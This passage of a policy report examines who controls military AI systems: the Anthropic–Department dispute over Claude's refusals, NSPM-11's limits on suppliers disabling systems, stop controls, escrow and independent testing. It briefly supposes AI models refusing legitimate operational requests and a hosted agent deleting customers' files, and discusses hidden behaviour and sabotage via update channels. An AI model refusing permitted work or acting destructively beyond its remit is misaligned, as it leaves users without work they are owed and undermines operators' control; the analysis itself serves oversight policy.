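| Build in refusals | Supplier, at any time | Supplier, before delivery | Developer, before release, though the buyer can retrain the model |
| Change or withdraw the model | Supplier | Government, which decides whether to install a new version | Buyer |
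| Stop the running system | Supplier and buyer | Government | Buyer |

Open weights give the buyer the most power and the least help, because the developer usually has no duty to diagnose a fault.

A vendor's control over a system depends on how it is deployed, as two versions of Claude show. Anthropic's commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for the Department as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

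### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage restrictions were already in place, and the Department had still granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, in the same AI strategy memorandum that accepted "imperfect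 alignment".

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that the company is essential to it.

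Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. He formally determined that it was a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

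Removal took longer than the 180 days allowed, which ran out on 2 September. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work was still unfinished. In the meantime, the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Even a very large buyer with other suppliers ready needed about half a year to replace one model.

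### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department relied on two laws. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers such acts by "any person".

The California court granted a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Department could not trust the company. The court added that the Department was free to choose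 another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

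The majority's decision depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Katsas held that a company manipulates how a model functions when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but in his view the law did not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought it did. Law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. The Department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

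Both pieces of evidence can be disputed. The refusals apparently happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. Amodei has also said that the company never objected to a particular military operation. But the Department only had to show that its judgement of the risk was reasonable, not that Claude would fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court took into account both Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. The court did so even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

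Developers train nearly every major language model to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reasoning the Department could treat almost any supplier of these models as a risk if it had grounds to fear that a refusal would disrupt its work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly says that the law could now reach domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. The ruling also conflates a supplier's power to restrict use by contract with its power to train a model to refuse. Anthropic's contract terms could not make Claude refuse anything, and accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed any trained refusals. A buyer worried about refusals during an operation needs to test for them, whatever the contract allows.

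Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign of a decision.

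For now, the California injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Department can still exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they must remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The two sides seem to disagree about what the terms forbade. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. RedState reports that Anthropic had allowed weapons development. The contract could easily have included a list of permitted and forbidden uses, with a worked example of each.

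### What other suppliers agreed to

In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11. The fact sheet does not give the terms of the agreements. OpenAI says its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, this list is longer than Anthropic's.

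The Department had also said it did not want the uses Anthropic excluded. In February its spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denied wanting to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the Department did not want these uses, the dispute was mostly about who decides which uses are allowed, which a company's summary of its contract does not settle.

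Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve a weapon such as a drone that searches a square of desert for radar vehicles, so a contract that permits "any lawful use" of a model could well allow the model to direct that drone. A contract that excludes autonomous weapons might or might not forbid this, depending on whether it defines the term in its own words or by the law in force at the time, and on who interprets the wording. Two suppliers could therefore announce the same limit but give up quite different amounts of control.

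### NSPM-11 and the power to intervene

The White House issued NSPM-11 in June, while the lawsuits were under way. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions.

The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes straight after "materially modify", and it is unclear how much of the list it qualifies. If it qualifies only modification, a company is barred from having any ability to disable such a system, even if it would use that ability only with permission. If it qualifies the whole list, the company may keep an off switch that it cannot use without approval. The White House fact sheet uses the more permissive reading, under which nobody may disable,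 degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". But the fact sheet is a summary, and it omits the ban on being able to "prevent use of" a system.

A supplier that hosts a model can always switch off its servers, even if doing so would breach its contract. If "capability" is taken literally, the provision would therefore push the most important systems onto government servers. However, the reference to contractual clauses suggests that a supplier's promise not to switch off a system will sometimes be enough.

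"Prevent use of" might also cover trained refusals. A supplier would be unwise to assume otherwise after the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate". The memorandum does not define "materially modify" either, so each contract needs its own list of changes that require approval.

The memorandum's restriction on suppliers is an instruction to agencies, and it binds a supplier only when an agency puts it into the supplier's contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects agencies to do so. The headline of The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* omits this step when it describes the memorandum as banning suppliers from "pulling the plug".

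As a penalty, the memorandum requires the responsible officials to direct the termination, as far as the law permits, of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes work as a subcontractor, so an agency might have to remove a model from a product it bought from another supplier. An agency can end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as having failed, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational needs or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

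One refusal to accept a term does not look like a repeated pattern. But these policies are mostly instructions to agencies, so it is hard for a company to know what conduct would be inconsistent with them. A supplier that suspended a faulty model twice in a year to protect its users might reasonably wonder whether the suspensions counted as a repeated pattern of such conduct.

### The case for government control

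Voters and courts can hold an elected government to account for how it uses force, while a software company answers mainly to its owners. If each supplier could veto military uses it disliked, the limits on national defence would depend on which company had the best model that year. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He has said that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He has also said that the exclusions concern "high-level usage areas" and not operations, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

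Declining to sell a product for some purpose gives a supplier less power than a veto would, provided that the government can buy elsewhere, as Hegseth said it could. The democratic argument therefore justifies choosing another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for stopping contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to defence.

Dependence is a better argument, because a government cannot change suppliers in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical product reserves control over lawful uses. Planners need to know in advance whether the model will work, and even rare refusals add up. A headquarters that sends 1,000 legitimate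 requests a day to a model that refuses one in 500 will meet about two refusals a day. However, a model sold without usage restrictions could refuse just as often.

The remaining worry is sabotage, by the supplier or by an intruder who takes over its update system. If a supplier can reach an off switch from outside, an enemy might reach it too. Trust in the supplier also matters because a buyer cannot rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting an opaque model. But this is true of every supplier of such models, as the government conceded in California. These risks are a reason to test each version independently and keep outsiders away from the running copy. They are not a reason to single out a company that stated its restrictions openly, since planners can work round a limit they know about.

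### The case for supplier limits

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons. Amodei wrote to the Department that the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". This argument deserves weight because a supplier has usually tested its model far more than any customer has, and it hears about failures from all its customers.

The supplier knows much less about the mission than the Department does, and it may be too cautious. The Department can reply that it has its own testers and a senior review for autonomous weapons. Because the disagreement is about reliability, evidence could settle it. The parties could exclude autonomous weapons until a named version passed agreed tests in a stated operating envelope, as judged by an outside evaluator. If the supplier still refused after that, its objection would be about something other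 than reliability.

The argument about surveillance concerned the law, so no test can settle it. Anthropic believed that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records from data brokers. With ten analysts it can study a few hundred people, but with a language model it might profile everyone in a city under the same legal authority. An "any lawful use" term permits this as soon as the agency's lawyers approve it, without a new decision by the legislature.

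Legislatures should close gaps in the law. A company is a poor substitute because it is unelected and can change its terms whenever it likes. But a supplier still has to decide what to do in the years before Congress acts, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, doubts that the executive will restrain itself. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. If a supplier's exclusion of a use expired once Congress had legislated on that use, the final decision would remain with Congress.

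Supplier limits might also prevent misuse by an official who ignores the law, but Anthropic's case for this is weak because it could not see how the Department used Claude Gov and could not intervene. Its terms would have stopped only people who cared about breaking a contract, though they might still have deterred some officials or given a whistleblower something to cite. The same facts weaken the government's case, because the terms could not have stopped an operation either.

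Punishing a supplier for saying what its model is not ready to do makes opaque models harder to govern. Buyers rely on suppliers to disclose where these models fail, and if doing so can lead to blacklisting, the next supplier may disclose less.

### Does a ban on intervention remove a safeguard?

Suppose the supplier of the imagery tool learns from another customer that the current version labels a new type of ambulance as a military lorry. If the supplier hosts the tool, it can withdraw that version the same afternoon, but under a rule like NSPM-11's it must first get the ministry's permission. If the ministry takes three days to answer and the tool processes images of 20 of these ambulances a day, it will mislabel up to 60 in the meantime.

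The ban changes nothing for an isolated installation, because the supplier never had a way to switch it off. Most of the most sensitive work is done on such installations, so the ban does the least harm where the stakes are highest. The supplier's most useful contribution is knowing about the fault, and the ban doesn't take that away. Once told about the ambulances, the ministry's engineers can reproduce in an hour an error they might never have found themselves. NSPM-11 neither forbids such a warning nor requires one. A contract that requires the supplier to report incidents at other customers should therefore also require the agency to respond to each report by a deadline.

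Waiting for government approval is a real problem where a hosted system can do harm faster than officials can reply. Overnight, a supplier may see the same agent deleting files at several customers when each customer has noticed at most one odd event. The government could approve a response in advance, agreeing that the supplier may suspend the agent if it deletes more than 1,000 files in ten minutes and that the agency can restart it at once. This would probably comply with NSPM-11 under the fact sheet's interpretation, because the government would know of the trigger and have approved it. Under the stricter interpretation, the agency would have to run the trigger itself.

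A supplier can also do harm by stopping a system. If it withdraws a model that helps to identify incoming missiles, losing the model may be much more dangerous than the fault the supplier is worried about. Although the supplier can judge the fault, only the operator can judge how dangerous it would be to go without the model.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects against | Where it fails |
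|---|---|---|
| Joint approval of changes | An update that harms the mission, or a government change that breaks a safeguard | An urgent repair, if one side does not answer |
| Notice before withdrawal | The sudden loss of a model | A fault too dangerous to leave running |
| Escrow, in which a neutral party holds a copy of the model | A supplier that goes bankrupt or leaves | A fault that only the supplier's engineers can diagnose |
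| Stops approved in advance | Fast harm that the supplier sees first | Harm that nobody thought to measure |

Joint approval suits changes to a model but not decisions to switch it off. If the ministry needed the supplier's consent to switch off the imagery tool, the supplier could veto the override. The contract should state what happens if one side does not respond to a proposed change. A memo-writing tool could accept a security fix automatically after 24 hours without a response. A missile-defence system should probably keep its old version until an official has agreed to the change.

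Notice periods are the cheapest remedy and would have eased much of the Department's worry about dependence. Its move away from Claude suggests that 30 days would be far too short for a widely used model, and that six months is closer to the time needed. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move if the Department preferred another supplier. A contract can make such help mandatory, name the staff who will provide it and set the price.

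An agency that collects the model's weights from escrow can keep the system running, but it can't explain a new failure or safely retrain the model unless it also has the test sets, the training tools and people who know how to use them. Escrow also creates another copy of the model that could be stolen. It makes most sense for a small supplier with a specialised product, such as the imagery tool, because the ministry could hire two or three of the supplier's engineers if the company failed.

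The outside evaluator that tests the model for the buyer could also give the government a second opinion, which none of these remedies provides. It could check both the supplier's claim that the model is unsafe for some use and the government's belief that it is safe. The evaluator would still know less than the developer, but neither side would have to rely entirely on the other's word when deciding whether to switch the system off or turn it back on.

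## Are the requirements applied in practice?

Many governments have written requirements for governable AI and appointed people to apply them, but there is much less public evidence that these requirements have changed, delayed or stopped a purchase. Goussac and Boulanin reviewed policy documents and research, held a closed workshop and interviewed officials and other experts. They still found it "difficult to establish" how states that are speeding up procurement apply their commitments on responsible military AI.

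Most of what governments publish is about rules and the officers responsible for them, which is weaker evidence that requirements are applied than contracts, trial records or rejected tools would be. For example, a defence ministry may require that analysts be able to stop an imagery tool. A contract clause requiring a stop control would be some evidence that the ministry enforces this rule. The record of a trial in which a supervisor used the control would be better evidence, and the best would be a tool that the ministry had sent back because the control failed.

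### Evidence that documents and posts exist

The UK Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each of its major organisations, as JSP 936 requires, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The article covers *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's account of its own progress. A named person now has to answer for each organisation's AI projects, but the appointments do not show whether any of these officers has ever held a project back.

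The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Department of Defense had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although many of its offices were already buying it. GAO recommended that the Department write such guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. The Department agreed. By May 2025 it had partly carried out the recommendation addressed to it, but those to the three services were still open because the services were waiting for the Department.

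The Department's inspector general set out to examine how the CDAO, the Department's AI office, buys AI and makes policy. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...* (2024) found that the CDAO was overdue with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out the Department's AI strategy. The inspector general therefore limited the evaluation to strategy and policy, and left the purchases for a possible later evaluation. The CDAO then produced the plan, and the inspector general closed the recommendation about it.

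Some of the evidence is secret. The inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists a classified February 2026 report on Maven, a system that searches imagery for potential targets and is probably the closest real equivalent of the ministry's imagery tool. That report may show whether the requirements are applied. The lack of public cases in which the Department rejected an ungovernable system is therefore only weak evidence that it never rejects one.

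### What happened to 13 purchases

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) examines purchases of 13 AI systems by the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the systems for variety, so the results may not hold for other federal purchases. GAO asked how agencies bought AI, what problems they met and whether they shared what they learned, but it did not set out to test whether anyone could override the systems.

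Agencies changed, rejected or retired several of them:

| System | What the agency did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Added performance requirements to later contracts | Early contracts did not let officials hold suppliers to account |
| Targeting aid for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle | Rejected a supplier's proposal | Licences would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year |
| Program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicide risk | Retired it before it entered production | It did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost |
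| Damage assessment from aerial images | Renewed it for a year, then retired it | GAO gives no reason for the retirement |
| Assistant for writing disaster plans | Retired it | GAO gives no reason |

These cases show that agencies can refuse or end an AI purchase. Two of the decisions were about money, and none of the stated reasons was that operators could not understand or stop the system. Agencies already have staff who routinely check whether a purchase is worth its price, and a governability requirement probably needs someone to check just as routinely whether it is met.

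Maven is the best evidence here that contract terms matter. The Department first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. This left officials with less power over suppliers, whom they found they could not hold to weekly deliverables. Officials are now setting performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the damage-assessment tool to find buildings damaged in disasters. Officials noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to make more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training pictures. They told the supplier about the problem with dwellings but did not document it, so FEMA staff using the tool after a later disaster, or under the same contract in another part of the country, might never have learned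 of it.

### Missing rules, people and access

GAO's cases also help to separate the causes of failure, which need different remedies.

Some failures came from missing rules. None of the four agencies required officials to record lessons from AI purchases, so the team that retired the suicide-risk program recorded none for VA's other projects on the same problem. All four agreed to change their policies. At GSA, a maintenance software supplier added a chatbot the agency had not requested. An agency can't test a feature against requirements it never set, so it needs a rule that also covers unrequested AI.

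A shortage of experts is harder to fix. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, told GAO that they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. A VA team buying software to help process benefit claims struggled to write useful criteria for choosing a supplier. Another rule would not have helped much, because the team could have copied a requirement for a 1% failure rate into the contract and still been unable to tell whether the supplier's test supported the figure.

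Other teams lacked contractual rights. The FEMA team that bought the planning assistant was short of time and used an existing contract that did not let it require the supplier to test the product after the award. The damage-assessment team could not share the model's results with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights to do so. Experts could have noticed both problems, but after the contract was signed they would have had to negotiate a solution with the supplier.

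GAO traces none of these failures to a formal waiver, but its auditors were not looking for waivers, and the most serious waivers concern weapons. The finding therefore does not show that waivers are harmless. Congress must now be notified of waivers under Directive 3000.09, so better evidence may follow, though it may not be public.

An agency can also fail to apply a rule, even without a waiver, because it doesn't recognise that the rule applies. VA's inspector general found that the agency had failed to acknowledge how widely its health staff were using AI chat tools in patient care, according to U.S. Medicine. Suppose an agency approves a chat tool for drafting letters and a doctor starts using it to summarise patients' records. The stricter rules for medical uses would go unapplied even though nobody had waived them. To notice this, the agency would have to check how staff use the tool,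 because the purchase file would still list only letter drafting.

### Faster buying in three countries

Pressure to buy quickly makes the requirements harder to apply. Goussac and Boulanin studied how Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom have sped up military procurement, though they do not present the three countries as typical.

Ukraine had the most urgent reason not to apply the requirements. It needed cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery, and Russian jamming kept cutting the links to remotely piloted ones, so it turned to drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. These drones are useful because they can keep operating without a link, but without a link nobody can override them remotely. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose rules for AI in defence because it wants rapid innovation without regulatory constraints.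 This may well be a reasonable choice for a country fighting for survival, but it is a poor precedent for a ministry in peacetime, which has time to run more trials.

The United States announced its Replicator initiative in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials used an open call for commercial products and a form of agreement outside the usual federal purchasing regulations. The Department of Defense said that Replicator would follow Directive 3000.09 and its AI principles. Goussac and Boulanin found no public account of how officials could fit the required reviews into the shorter timetable, so outsiders cannot check whether they did.

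Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for an equipment programme and three for a digital one. It brings in expert advice at the start, which could help catch a missing stop control while it is still cheap to add. However, the model does not set out how the ministry's commitment to responsible AI should affect a purchase. A project manager therefore has a firm delivery date but must look elsewhere for the duty to make the system governable, and is likely to give the date more attention when the two conflict.

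### Who can test a supplier's claims?

A government can impose a deadline without losing much assurance if its testers can work fast enough to meet it. In the United States, the armed services run most weapons tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees their work. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of embarrassing weapon failures.

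In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by more than half. He argued that it slowed the deployment of good weapons and performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former officials told the magazine that weapons might reach the field faster, but at the risk of losing critical independent oversight. The office also removed 99 programmes from its oversight list, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cuts.

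GAO's review suggests that the cuts went beyond work that duplicated what the services already did well, which weakens Hegseth's argument. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO concluded that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" that the office can provide (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

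The gap is widest for weapons that the Department buys quickly. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

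Directive 3000.09 relies on the test director to decide what testing an autonomous weapon needs when a change creates new operating states. The rule is still in force, but fewer people are now available to apply it. If 20 such weapons each received a monthly update, somebody would have to consider 240 changes a year. Testers also need to contribute before the contract fixes what data they will get. GAO recommended that the Department require testers to contribute to acquisition strategies, and the Department agreed, but it had not revised its policies as of March 2026.

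Britain is trying to build some testing capacity. The ministry developed its AI Model Arena with Advai, a British company, to compare models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. A shared platform could save project teams from designing their own tests, and would give small teams access to expertise they could not hire. Goussac and Boulanin describe the benefit as potential, since the Arena began as a pilot.

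The Arena would leave much of an override untested, so even after a good score the ministry would have to try the stop control with its own queue software and supervisors. Suppliers may also learn to do well on a fixed set of benchmarks without improving at the real task. The US budget office's guidance therefore advises agencies to test on data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resembles the data in actual use.

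Buyers can do some useful testing with modest resources. Maven's managers gave several companies small contracts and tried out their products before committing to larger contracts. GSA runs leading language models through the same set of tests over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. An agency could add ten trials of the stop button to either exercise at little cost. Ten trials are too few to show that the failure rate is low, but they would quickly reveal a button that doesn't work.

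### Do speed and assurance conflict?

Faster procurement conflicts with governability requirements only when it saves time by cutting checks. GAO reports that a standard federal contract can take two years at VA, and that contract approval alone can take up to a year. If testing took three months of a 24-month purchase, abolishing it would save only those three months, while halving the other 21 would save more than ten and keep every test.

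Hegseth signed a counter-drone memorandum on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it is meant to speed up the approval of systems that detect or stop hostile drones, but it leaves the rules on their operational use unchanged.

| What the memorandum introduces | Time it could save | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An owner and a deadline for each approval step | Weeks in which nobody acts | Very little, if the owner has enough staff |
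| Legal reviews of weapons within ten days of receiving the required information | Waiting for lawyers | Lawyers approve a learned system on thin test evidence |
| Interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk | Waiting for long-term documents | A temporary approval becomes permanent |
| Use of another organisation's approvals and test results | Repeated tests | The system meets conditions that nobody tested |
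| A signed explanation for each refusal | Casual or unexplained refusals | Officials find it easier to approve than to refuse |

The ten-day limit need not weaken a legal review, because the ten days start only when the lawyers have the information they need. For an AI system, that information should include error rates in the intended conditions of use. If only a technical description is required, ten days will be enough to read it but not to find out how the system behaves. The duty to explain refusals is useful because it exposes officials who block a system out of habit, but it also gives officials an incentive to approve. Requiring them to explain approvals as well would remove that incentive.

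The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The case for this is strong. Suppose drones attack a front-line base four times a month, one attack in four kills a person, and a new system would stop half the attacks. Three more months of testing would then lead to 1.5 more deaths on average. If the tests have a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise bring down a friendly helicopter with four people aboard, they would prevent 0.4 deaths on average, so the base should have the system now.

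The answer is different for a domestic base that expects one attack in ten years. A three-month delay there would lead to about 0.003 expected deaths, so the same tests would be well worth waiting for. A commander can make this comparison only with some estimate of how often the system fails, which comes mainly from testing. Tests are therefore still needed when delay is counted as a risk, but weighing that risk helps to decide which tests must come before use and which can come after.

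A good override makes early use safer. The front-line base could turn the new system off whenever a friendly helicopter is due, which might remove most of the danger while testing continues. The X-62A team could change its AI agents every day because a separate safety system limited what they could do. With such a safeguard, an interim approval is reasonable if it specifies the restrictions, who can stop the system and when the approval ends.

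Reusing approvals is riskier because two bases can face the same drones in very different surroundings. The memorandum lets commanders who face the same threat rely on tests that another organisation has accepted, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This prevents waste when six bases want the same product, but a system that works well in an empty desert may confuse drones with birds on the coast or endanger airliners near a city. FEMA's officials expected this kind of trouble when their model moved to a new region.

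CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation* raised this problem in 2019, asking how the Department could keep its AI traceable while its offices shared software and relied on each other's authorisations. Before relying on another base's tests, an official could quickly check whether the model version, surroundings, nearby aircraft, likely targets and operators' training are the same. If only the surroundings differ, testers can repeat the trials that depend on them and accept the other results, which might take two days rather than three months.

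Goussac and Boulanin note that, in Ukraine's experience, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the other side adapts. This is a reason to buy faster, because a product that arrives after two years may already be obsolete. It is also a reason to put an expiry date on test results.

### Project Agincourt and the independence of testers

Two days after signing the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the new command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review, the Pentagon office leading the project will try a new way of buying that connects operators, developers and manufacturers, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding. A day later, the Army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and other equipment by fiscal year 2028.

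Bringing operators and developers together could improve governability. An operator who tries a prototype may quickly find that the stop command is three menus deep, and the developer can move it before the design is fixed. In a slower process, the operator might not see the system until after the ministry had paid for it.

The danger is that the organisation fielding autonomous systems may also judge their test results. According to National Law Review, a single task force is likely to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own operational test authority. That command, whose purpose is to field autonomous systems quickly, would then help decide whether they are ready, while the independent test office has lost more than half its staff. Even if the command's testers are honest, they may accept a doubtful result when a deadline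 is close.

Vincent reports that Project Agincourt's leaders plan to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. Congress could let the command run its own tests on condition that the independent office receives all the data, including data from failed trials, and can repeat any trial it chooses. Repeating one stop trial in twenty would add little delay, and the command's testers would not know in advance which trials the office would pick.
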